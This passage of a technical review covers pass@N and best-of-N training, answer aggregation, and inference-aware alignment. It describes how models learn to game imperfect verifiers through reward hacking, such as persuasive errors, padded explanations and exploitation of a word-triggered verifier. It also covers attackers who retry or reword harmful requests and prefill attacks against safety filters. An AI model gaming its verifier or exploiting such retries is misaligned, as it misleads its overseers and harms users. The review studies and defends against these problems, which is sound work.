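On CodeContests, the model's score fell 5.6 points at one attempt and rose 6.6 points at ten. On TACO, its score at ten attempts rose 4.5 points with almost no loss at one attempt. Pass@8 fell during ordinary training but rose from the start during pass@8 training, so stopping ordinary training early wouldn't have closed the whole gap.

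The same model showed no clear benefit on MATH, where it already solved about 90% of the training problems within four attempts. With so many correct answers per group, the leave-one-out advantages were nearly always zero. An 8B model gained less than the 70B model on CodeContests, probably because it solved too few problems. For a given N, the method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not often. On MATH, the 8B model's advantage at pass@4 was also smaller on test problems than on training problems. Tang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes more effective updates in the same number of steps, and that this partly compensates for its less suitable objective.

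The other main difficulty is noise. For a hard problem the pass@N weight is close to N, so the problem's contribution to the gradient's variance grows like N², and a few lucky successes can dominate an update. Ousherovitch and Tewari limit the noise by using the supervised weight in reinforcement learning too, and by capping it. The supervised weight reduces the weight of a very hard problem from N to 1, so the hardest problems lose the extra emphasis that pass@N would give them.

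Because of this noise, the objective that matches the deployed N isn't always the best one to train on. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the pass@N objectives for many values of N, giving each a share proportional to 1/N. With infinitely many terms, the weights add up to

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

and ∇p/p is the gradient of log p, so the mixture is the same as maximising the likelihood of a correct answer. The weight is 50 at p = 0.02 and 2 at p = 0.5, so problems of moderate difficulty keep some influence. In comparisons on mazes, school mathematics and a 4B Qwen model, training for one particular pass@N did not necessarily give the best result at that N.

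Pass@N training can also help the ordinary reinforcement learning that follows it. Reinforcement learning with checked answers needs at least one success to learn from, and a model that makes more varied attempts finds one more often. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned one model with ordinary supervised training and another for pass@16, then gave both the same ordinary reinforcement learning. The model fine-tuned for pass@16 reached a higher pass@1, 5.56% against 4.06%, but the test had only 100 questions.

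### Dividing the attempts among several policies

Drawing N answers from one policy is wasteful even if the policy is as varied as possible. In an example from Mahajan and colleagues, a problem has five kinds of solution, and a policy that chooses each kind with probability 0.2 produces all five in five attempts only 3.84% of the time. Five policies that each specialise in a different kind would produce all five every time, with one attempt each.

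Splitting attempts between two different policies can also raise the chance that at least one succeeds, even when the average success rate stays the same. Two independent attempts by a policy with a 50% success rate both fail 25% of the time. If one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, the average is still 50%, but when each makes one attempt, both fail only 9% of the time.

Mahajan and colleagues therefore train five *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters added to a shared language model, and draw one answer from each. All five learn together from the group's result, with no separate reward for diversity. On Sudoku puzzles, the five adapters reached a pass@5 of 80.3%, compared with 74.2% for a single adapter. A single adapter five times as large also scored 74.2%, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. The adapters also specialised, since 44.0% of the puzzles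 were solved by exactly one of the five and only 6.0% by all five.

### Learning to combine answers

Majority vote fails when the most common answer is wrong, and open-ended problems may have no program that can pick out the correct one. An alternative is aggregation, in which a language model reads the candidates and writes a final answer that may differ from all of them.

*The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an aggregator, a model that produces a final answer from a group of candidate solutions. Another model, which stays fixed, supplies the candidates, and the aggregator earns a reward if its final answer is correct. If the most common answer is correct in most of the training groups, the aggregator gets too little practice at recognising a correct minority. If it is wrong in all of them, the aggregator succeeds too rarely to learn much.

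*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) trains one model both to solve problems and to combine candidate solutions, but the candidates come from the reference model. As training proceeds, the model's own solutions become different from the ones it has practised combining. ParaGator, a method from Aggarwal and colleagues, removes this mismatch by having the current model write both the candidates and the final answer. It gives the candidates a pass@k reward, which favours variety, and the final answer an ordinary reward for correctness.

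Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, reward only the final answer. For each problem, training has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions independently.
2. The training program forms different sets of these solutions. For each set, the model reads the solutions and writes several final answers.
3. A set's score is the share of its final answers that are correct. Each final answer is compared with the others from the same set.
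4. Each original solution receives the average advantage of the sets that contain it.

For example, suppose the sets AB, AC and BC lead to correct final answers 75%, 25% and 50% of the time. The average is 50%, so the sets have advantages of 0.25, −0.25 and 0. Solution A gets 0, B gets 0.125 and C gets −0.125. B becomes more probable even if its own final answer was wrong, because the model did better after reading it.

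Hamid and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen model with SPIRAL and compared the results with those of GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that rewards each answer separately. Both methods used the same number of tokens per problem during training. Measured by pass@k, SPIRAL used attempts up to 11 times as efficiently as GRPO. It also did up to 13.5% better when the model repeatedly combined its own solutions, four at a time. The two methods were about equal when the model wrote a single solution or took a majority vote. The benefit was therefore limited to procedures that can use varied solutions, which excludes majority voting because a vote doesn't favor a correct solution that only one attempt finds.

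It is unclear how much SPIRAL gains from rewarding wrong but useful solutions. Aggarwal and colleagues found that their model could not build a correct answer from candidates that were all wrong, so pass@k set an upper limit on aggregation. If this holds generally, a wrong solution can help only alongside a correct one, and a pass@k reward for the candidates captures most of their usefulness. Hamid and colleagues want the model to start over when no candidate looks promising, which would let it exceed that limit, but their experiments don't measure how often it does so.

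## How can alignment training account for selection by reward?

For open-ended requests, such as writing a letter of apology, no program can check whether the answer is correct, so a reward model supplies the scores for both training and best-of-N. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) derives the reward that a developer should train on when a known selection procedure will follow. It also covers worst-of-N, where an attacker repeats a request until the model gives an answer it should have refused to give.

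### Win rates after selection

Raw reward scores are hard to compare between prompts. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relationship between score and rank varied from one prompt to the next. They therefore replace the score with the *calibrated reward*, which is the answer's percentile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ · P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)), with z drawn from π_ref

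An answer with a calibrated reward of 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the reference model's answers. Stretching or squeezing the reward scale doesn't change the calibrated reward as long as the order of the answers stays the same. If ties are negligible, the calibrated rewards of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

The ordinary *win rate* is the chance that one answer from the trained model beats one from the reference model, which equals the average calibrated reward of the trained model's answers. The win rate after selection, W_T, applies the procedure T to both models first. With best-of-4, each model writes four answers, and the two best ones compete. InfAlign's objective is

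maximise W_T(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The penalty compares the raw policies, not the selected answers, because the model must stay useful for tasks that don't use this selection. If the penalty compared T(π) with T(π_ref), a change of variables would reduce the problem to ordinary alignment.

Selection changes the distribution of answers in a simple way. The best of N answers falls below percentile u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives N·u^(N−1), so the probabilities after selection are

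best-of-N: N · π(y|x) · C(x, y)^(N−1)

worst-of-N: N · π(y|x) · (1 − C(x, y))^(N−1)

where C is now the percentile among π's own answers. Best-of-4 multiplies the probability of an answer at the 90th percentile by 2.9, one at the median by 0.5, and one at the 10th percentile by 0.004. Worst-of-4 does the reverse.

Two invented policies show why the ordinary win rate can be misleading. Both have a KL divergence of 0.193 from the reference model. The first has the same distribution as the reference model's best-of-2. The second gives the top tenth of answers a total probability of 32.8% instead of 10% and scales down the rest equally. Their win rates against the reference model are:

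| Comparison | Best-of-2 policy | Top-tenth policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer each | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| Best of four each | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Worst of four each | 80.2% | 58.3% |

The best-of-2 policy is better for a user who reads one answer and much better against an attacker who makes four attempts, but the top-tenth policy is better for a system that keeps the best of four answers.

### The transformed reward

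Ordinary KL-penalised training on a reward R has the solution π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any selection procedure, there is a reward R that makes this solution the best policy for that procedure, because if π\* is the best policy, then R = β · log(π\*/π_ref) produces it.

This result is no practical help by itself, because computing R requires π\*. A second theorem says more about R when T changes smoothly with the policy:

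R(x, y) = ∂W_T/∂π(y|x), evaluated at π = π\*

The reward for an answer should therefore be how much the win rate after selection would rise if the model gave that answer slightly more probability. With no selection, this is the calibrated reward. In general, R and π\* each depend on the other, and solving for both in a real language model would require summing over every possible answer.

The problem is much easier for best-of-N and worst-of-N, because they depend only on how the answers rank. If ties are negligible, R is a function Φ of the percentile u, and the same Φ works for every prompt, reward model and reference model. For best-of-N its slope is

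Φ′(u) = N² · F(u)^(N−1) · u^(N−1)

where F(u) is the share of the trained policy's answers below percentile u. Moving an answer from just below u to just above it changes the outcome only if the policy's other N − 1 answers are all worse and the reference model's best answer lies at u. With N = 4 and a policy still close to the reference, the slope is 16u⁶, which is 0.25 at the median and 8.5 at the 90th percentile. For worst-of-N, 1 − F(u) and 1 − u replace F(u) and u, so the slope is steepest at the bottom.

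### Calibrate, transform, train

The practical method, InfAlign-CTRL, has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, the reference model writes K answers and the reward model scores them. The calibrated reward of a new answer is the share of these K answers that it beats.
2. A function Φ, chosen for the selection procedure, transforms the calibrated reward.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model on the transformed reward.

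Balashankar and colleagues compute the best Φ numerically, but find that simple exponentials do almost as well: exp(10u) for best-of-4 and −exp(−10u) for worst-of-4. The table compares them with u, which is optimal when there is no selection, and with log u:

| Transformed reward | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | 100th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
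| log u | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | 0 |
| exp(10u) | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 | 22,026 |
| −exp(−10u) | −0.37 | −0.007 | −0.0001 | −0.00005 |

Only the differences within a row matter, since a developer can adjust the overall scale through β. With u, an improvement from the 50th to the 90th percentile is worth four times as much as one from the 90th to the 100th, and with log u, 5.6 times as much. With exp(10u), the improvement from the 90th to the 100th is worth 1.75 times as much as the one from the 50th to the 90th, so the largest gains come from making excellent answers more common. With −exp(−10u), moving an answer from the 10th percentile to the 50th is worth 55 times as much as moving one from the 50th to the 90th.

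A steep transformation magnifies errors in the percentiles. With K = 100 samples, an estimate near the 90th percentile has a standard error of three points, which changes exp(10u) by about a third. An answer that beats all 100 samples gets the maximum reward whether it is slightly or vastly better.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* that InfAlign-CTRL is limited to best-of-N-type procedures, win rates and a single reward. Their algorithm removes these restrictions by using the derivative in the second theorem. It estimates this derivative from a group of sampled answers at each training step, so it doesn't need a fixed function of the percentile.

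### Best-of-N distillation as a special case

Distilling best-of-N into the model corresponds to the transformation log u. Substituting R = log u and β = 1/(N − 1) into the solution for KL-penalised training gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((N − 1) · log u) = π_ref(y|x) · u^(N−1)

This is the reference model's best-of-N distribution. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same equivalence, with a small correction for cases where the model writes the same answer more than once. Choosing N therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty, β. Distilling best-of-2 corresponds to β = 1, and distilling best-of-16 to β = 1/15.

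Sessa and colleagues observe that the logarithm mainly trains the model to avoid bad answers, because it is steepest near zero. This is consistent with imitating best-of-N, which almost never returns a bad answer. Learning to avoid bad answers also explains the best-of-2 policy's 80.2% in the worst-of-4 comparison.

According to *Faster WIND* (2024), Gui and colleagues, who developed BoNBoN, showed that best-of-N comes close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence. That result concerns single answers. If a model has learned best-of-n, taking the best of N of its answers is equivalent to taking the best of nN from the reference model. This beats the reference model's best of N with probability n/(n + 1) for every N. The best-of-2 policy therefore wins two-thirds of the time with one answer or with four, while the top-tenth policy's advantage grows with N.

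In practice, distillation also needs percentiles. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) estimates them from samples and notes that the logarithm of such an estimate is biased. For example, if an answer's true percentile is 0.10 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the average logarithm is −2.45 instead of −2.30. The bias is largest for bad answers, where the logarithm is most curved.

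A large N makes the target more sensitive to these errors, so Sessa and colleagues distil a small N repeatedly. In each round, the model learns to match the best-of-2 distribution of its starting point, then becomes the starting point for the next round. Five perfect rounds would reproduce best-of-32 without drawing 32 answers for a prompt. The loss combines imitation of the selected answers, which keeps the model's answers varied, and a policy gradient, which concentrates the model on likely good answers. On a summarisation task, the combination matched the best-of-8 distribution better overall than either part alone.

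### Results with PaLM-2

Balashankar and colleagues tested InfAlign-CTRL on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, with K = 100. The tasks were helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. They trained with several strengths of the KL penalty and compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning, BOND, BoNBoN and IPO (a method that optimises the ordinary win rate). The gains over the best of these methods, with N = 4, were:

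| Task | Selection | Transformation | Gain in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | best-of-4 | exp(10u) | up to 3% |
| Summarisation | best-of-4 | exp(10u) | up to 8% |
| Harmlessness | worst-of-4 | −exp(−10u) | up to 5% |

The method also beat the others at other values of N. The exponents that worked best in training were those the numerical analysis had predicted. This is good evidence for the theory, because the analysis used only an idealised model with evenly spread rewards.

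Some of the gain may come from calibration alone. With Φ(u) = u and no selection, the method did better than the alternatives on both dialogue tasks and about as well on summarisation. GRPO also judges each answer against others for the same prompt. A version of GRPO limited to one round, with 100 answers per prompt, did about as well as InfAlign-CTRL on single answers but worse with best-of-4. The best-of-4 difference is easier to attribute to the transformation.

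The judge in these experiments was a model, the larger PaLM-2 M. It agreed with human preferences on 77.7% of comparisons for helpfulness, 77.0% for harmlessness and 76.4% for summaries. Human raters often agree with one another less than 77% of the time on these tasks, so a much more accurate judge may not be possible. If the errors were random, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as about 5.4. Shared bias is a bigger concern. The judge and the reward model used in training belong to the same family and were trained on the same preference datasets, so both may favour answers that people would not.

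Calibration took about 29% of the total training time. It happens once per prompt and needs no gradient calculations, but a developer could use the same computation to run ordinary training for longer or to generate more answers per request.

### Retries and rare harmful answers

If each answer has probability p of being harmful, an attacker who makes n independent tries gets at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, by the pass@N formula.

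| Chance per answer | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand tries will pass most tests that sample each prompt once, but an attacker with a script can easily make a thousand tries. To keep the chance of at least one harmful answer over those tries below 1%, the developer must reduce p, the probability of a harmful answer on each try, from 0.001 to about 0.00001.

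Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this effect on 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer under greedy search and at least once in 10,000 random samples:

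| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small open models, and another model judged which answers were harmful. With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on that model's answers, but some of the percentages are probably too high.

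Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. For example, if the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. The method requires access to the model's weights.

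Attackers can also change the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most successful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Worst-of-N training lowers the risk for the prompts in the training set, so its protection against rewording depends on how well the model generalises to other wordings.

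If prompt i has a chance pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer across n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few prompts may account for nearly all of it. If 999 prompts each have a chance of one in a million and one has a chance of 0.1, the total is about 10%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment. In extrapolations from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is the difference between a 9.5% and a 63% chance in the table above. The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts resemble test prompts, and a determined attacker can choose prompts that don't.

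### Training on the low tail

In principle, removing rare harmful answers requires little change from the reference model. A policy that never gives the worst 0.1% of that model's answers and keeps the others in the same proportions has a KL divergence from it of only 0.001, about one two-hundredth of that of the best-of-2 policy above. The KL penalty therefore does little to prevent the removal of harmful answers, but the training algorithm has to find them and measure how bad they are.

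Worst-of-N training with a small N seldom encounters rare harmful answers. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, the worst of four is harmful 0.4% of the time, and the worst of 32 about 3% of the time. An improvement in the worst of four answers is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who makes a thousand attempts.

Percentiles also don't measure severity. The bottom 0.1% of answers may be dull recipes for a prompt about pancakes and usable instructions for a prompt about poisons, but the calibrated reward is the same in both cases. With only 100 samples per prompt, it also can't distinguish the worst answer in a thousand from the worst in a hundred. Even with exact percentiles, −exp(−10u) gives them similar rewards, −0.99 and −0.90. A developer who cares mainly about severe harm needs a reward that reflects how severe the harm is, at least for the worst answers.

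Limiting the average harm has a different weakness, because many very safe answers can offset a rare terrible one. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead maximise the average reward of the worst share α of answers to each prompt, which is the conditional value-at-risk from the section on regret. Their model takes α as an input, so a medical service could choose a small α and a creative-writing service a large one without retraining. In their experiments, mostly on a 70-million-parameter model, this single model performed about as well as separate models trained for each α. But even a small α can be too large for very rare harms. With α = 0.05, a harmful answer that occurs once in a thousand tries makes up only 2% of the worst 5% of answers.

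As training succeeds, bad answers become rarer and so harder to train against. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when it samples that answer, which takes 1,000 samples on average at p = 0.001 and 100,000 at p = 0.00001. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to write answers that have low rewards but are still fairly likely under the main model. The main model learns from its own samples as usual and also lowers the probability of the answers that the second model finds. The second model continues to train as the main model changes, so that it can find the remaining failures.

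Zhao and colleagues ran a test with two-token continuations of "This man is a", where they could calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Ordinary methods reduced it quickly and then almost stopped, while RePULSe reduced it much further with nearly the same average reward. RePULSe also achieved a better balance between average reward and rare bad answers on models with 135 million and one billion parameters, despite making half as many updates to the main model. However, a bad answer in these two larger tests was one that scored below a threshold on the same reward model used in training, so the results show fewer low scores, not necessarily less harm. The attack tests used only ten prompts, and Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder on models that rarely fail. The second model would also be dangerous if stolen, since its purpose is to produce bad answers.

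### Filtering answers at deployment

The developer can use selection too. If the system writes two independent answers to each request and a perfect safety selector picks between them, the user sees a harmful answer only when both are harmful. If each answer is harmful with probability p = 0.001, this happens once in a million requests, so an attacker who tries a thousand times has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer instead of 63%. The protection is much weaker if an attack makes most answers harmful. At p = 0.9, the best of eight answers is still harmful 43% of the time.

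*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of defence on Llama 3 8B against an attack that forces the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase. A smaller safety model chose among the possible answers. With the same amount of computation, about 50% of attacks succeeded against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search call the safety model so often that they can consider fewer answers. Qiu and colleagues reduced the number of calls by using a safety model that scores every possible next token at once, and their version of beam search then did better than best-of-N.

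Another approach is to make small adjustments to the numerical representation of each prompt until a moderation service gives the answer a low harm score. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) removed nearly all flagged answers on two benchmarks this way. But it sampled only three answers per prompt, at a low temperature that favours the most typical answer, and used the same service to adjust the prompts and judge the results. Three safe answers reveal very little about rare harmful answers to a prompt, since a model that is harmful 63% of the time would still produce three safe answers in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 safe answers to the same prompt.

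Imperfect selectors also limit how far filtering can reduce the risk. Suppose the safety selector rates one harmful answer in ten as highly as a safe one and chooses at random between equal ratings. With p = 0.001 and two answers per request, the user then sees a harmful answer about once in 10,000 requests, a hundred times as often as with a perfect selector. Someone who tries a thousand times has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Drawing more answers per request hardly reduces the risk, because each extra answer is another chance to produce a harmful one that the selector rates too highly.

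## What does a model learn from a selector that makes mistakes?

When a selector makes mistakes, drawing more samples can make the final answer worse. Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly 30% of the time, gives a plainly wrong answer 69% of the time, and gives a persuasive wrong answer 1% of the time. The verifier scores persuasive errors 1, correct answers 0.9 and plain errors 0. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the samples include at least one correct answer and no persuasive error, which has probability

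0.99^N − 0.69^N

The first term is the probability of drawing no persuasive error, and the second subtracts the probability that every answer is plainly wrong. Accuracy rises from 30% with one answer to 73% with four and peaks at 88% with ten. It then falls to 37% with a hundred, although a hundred answers almost certainly include a correct one. This is reward hacking through selection alone, without any training. Calibrating the scores, as InfAlign does, would not help because it keeps the answers in the same order.

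### Rewarding the outcome or the score

Training can make the policy's persuasive errors more or less frequent, depending on the reward. Chow and colleagues distinguish the verifier's score r, which determines the selected answer, from the true outcome R, which can serve as the reward. For mathematics problems with known solutions, R is available during training even if only r is available at deployment.

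If g is the probability of a correct answer and h that of a persuasive error, the accuracy of best-of-N is (1 − h)^N − (1 − g − h)^N. With N = 16, turning 0.1 percentage points of persuasive errors into plain errors raises accuracy by 1.4 points. Turning 0.1 points of plain errors into correct answers raises it by only 0.006 points, because sixteen samples nearly always include a correct answer. Training on R through best-of-16 therefore mainly removes persuasive errors. Ordinary training on R with single answers doesn't reward replacing a persuasive error with a plain one, since both are wrong.

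If the reward is r, the incentive reverses. Turning plain errors into persuasive ones then raises the expected score of the selected answer 26 times as much as turning the same number into correct answers. With single answers the ratio is only 1.1, so simulating the selection during training makes a flawed reward much more harmful in this example. The table shows the effect on accuracy if g stays at 30%:

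| Persuasive errors | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 30% | 76% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 30% | 73% | 85% | 37% |
| 5% | 30% | 64% | 44% | 1% |

Single-answer accuracy is the same in every row, so a test that samples each problem once would miss the difference.

### A gradient with two rewards

The gradient that Chow and colleagues derive for best-of-N contains both r and R:

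E[(R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y)] − λ · E[(R(y) − b) · 1{r(y′) > r(y)} · ∇log π(y′)]

Here y is the answer that best-of-N returns, y′ is an ordinary sample from the policy, and b is the average outcome of the returned answers. The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the verifier ranks y′ above y and 0 otherwise, and λ grows roughly in proportion to N. The formula relies on a smooth approximation to the best-of-N distribution.

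In the example, suppose best-of-16 returns a correct answer. The first term makes that answer more probable, and the second makes every answer that would have outranked it less probable. Only persuasive errors outrank a correct answer, so they lose probability even when none of the sixteen samples was one. If best-of-16 returns a persuasive error, the first term lowers its probability directly. Persuasive errors are only 1% of the raw samples but 15% of the answers best-of-16 returns, so selection also makes these rare errors appear more often in training.

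Replacing R with r changes the signs. The returned answers score 0.91 on average, so a persuasive error that scores 1 counts as better than average, and a correct answer that scores 0.9 counts as slightly worse.

### Robustness or dependence?

Chow and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Gemma 2B and a learned verifier that made many mistakes. Before training, at least one of 32 answers was correct on 60.0% of problems (pass@32), but the verifier chose a correct answer on only 26.8%. Training with the verifier as the selector and the true outcome as the reward raised best-of-32 accuracy to 30.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's score did poorly, which Chow and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

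They also trained models with the true outcome in both roles, so selection during training was always correct. One of these models reached the pass@32 of 67.0% reported earlier. But when the learned verifier chose among its answers, it did substantially worse than the model trained with that verifier, even though that model's pass@32 had barely improved. The verifier could not identify the extra correct answers, so they helped little. Chow and colleagues conclude that training with the verifier used for selection at test time is critical.

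They think the model has learned to produce answers that are robust to the verifier's mistakes. Their model also lost less accuracy than the base model at high sampling temperatures, where more of the answers the verifier scores are bad. But the same result could mean that the model has become dependent on that verifier, by learning to avoid the errors it overrates while still making errors it catches. If errors that a different verifier overrates make up 1% of all the model's answers, best-of-100 accuracy in the example would fall back to about 37% with that verifier, however well the model had adapted to the first one. This is co-adaptation to a selector, and an agent can become dependent on its harness in a similar way.

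Much of the gain seems to come from a better policy rather than from co-adaptation with the verifier. Accuracy with one answer, which involves no verifier at test time, rose from 22% to 26%, and selecting from 32 answers added about five points both before and after training. The part of the gain due to the better policy should remain if the verifier changes. Testing with a second verifier that has similar accuracy but makes different mistakes would measure how much came from co-adaptation.

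### Training on the verifier's verdict

Many tasks have no R to train on, and even unit tests may be incomplete. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when the verifier's verdict is the only reward. It uses the same three classes of answer as the example, but its verifier gives correct answers and persuasive errors the same reward.

Training then raises the total probability of accepted answers, but the verdict doesn't determine how this total divides between correct answers and errors. If the model has a separate parameter for each class, their growth condition means that the errors' share of accepted answers grows only if it is already above one half. In a real network the classes share parameters, so an update that favours correct answers over plain errors may favour persuasive errors even more. In one of their simulations, accuracy rose throughout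 when errors began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as 50%.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment was designed to make this failure easy, and the model had been trained on copying the hint before reinforcement learning began. The result shows how far accuracy can fall while the reward rises, but not how often this happens in practice.

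A verifier's error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning down, whereas errors that the policy can learn to trigger may ruin it. If a verifier randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the average reward is still 0.8 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so training still favors correct answers. In one experiment the review cites, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions only reduced a Qwen model's final score on a mathematics test from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers.

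In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this damage exactly. Their models explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request by listing features of the request, and a computer could work out which features had determined the decision. One imperfect verifier rewarded any list that was sufficient to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant features never lowered the score. Training on it brought the verifier's score to 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its lists, in one case citing eight features when three would have been right. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87.

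Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it picks the worse of two explanations. The verifier that encouraged padding had an error of 21%, and one that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision had an error of 50%. But the second verifier did less damage, leaving the true score at 0.71. It gave nearly every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A developer needs to know which mistakes a verifier makes as well as how many. Across ten repeat runs with other models and settings, the padding verifier always left the model worse off than exact training, but how much worse varied too much to predict.

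### How many answers are too many?

Even if the policy stays fixed, the developer has to decide how hard to search with an imperfect reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

when N is large enough. R_max is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the policy's own answers. C is the *coverage*, which is large if good answers are rare. In the example it is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

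The first term falls as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second rises because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as probable. If the reward model's errors are concentrated on a few answers, selection can therefore multiply the average squared error by N. In the example, ε² is about 0.013, so the second term is 0.36 at N = 10, although persuasive errors lower accuracy by only 10 points. At N = 100 the term exceeds 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

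The best N balances the two terms, and the regret then scales as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can't do better in general, although another method achieves a regret proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the regret is about 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the other method, ignoring the other factors.

Their method, *InferenceTimePessimism*, doesn't always take the top answer. It samples answers with probability proportional to

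π_ref(y|x) · max(0, r(x, y) − t)/β

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores slightly higher becomes only slightly more probable. The developer sets β, which limits how much the probability of any answer can increase, so N can grow without weakening the guarantee.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, challenge the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal. They measure performance by win rate, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers rather than from true numerical rewards. On this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This result is compatible with the earlier conclusion, because missing a rare answer with a thousand times the reward of the others greatly reduces the expected reward but hardly changes the win rate.

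Best-of-N can still go wrong when judged by win rate if N is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to choose at random from the top 1/M of the candidates, keeping M fixed as N grows. The table applies both remedies to the example, with as many samples as they need. The last column shows the results if training on the verifier's score raises persuasive errors to 20% and leaves correct answers at 30%.

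| Selection rule | Accuracy with 1% persuasive errors | Accuracy with 20% persuasive errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 30% | 30% |
| Best of 10 | 88% | 11% |
| Best of 100 | 37% | 0% |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice from the top hundredth | 0% | 0% |
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.1 | 96% | 48% |
| Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.01 | 87% | 0% |

Both methods can beat the best choice of N, but they need a suitable M or β, and a developer who doesn't know the verifier's errors may choose a bad value. They also rely on the exploitable errors being rare, and training on the selector's score can make those errors common.

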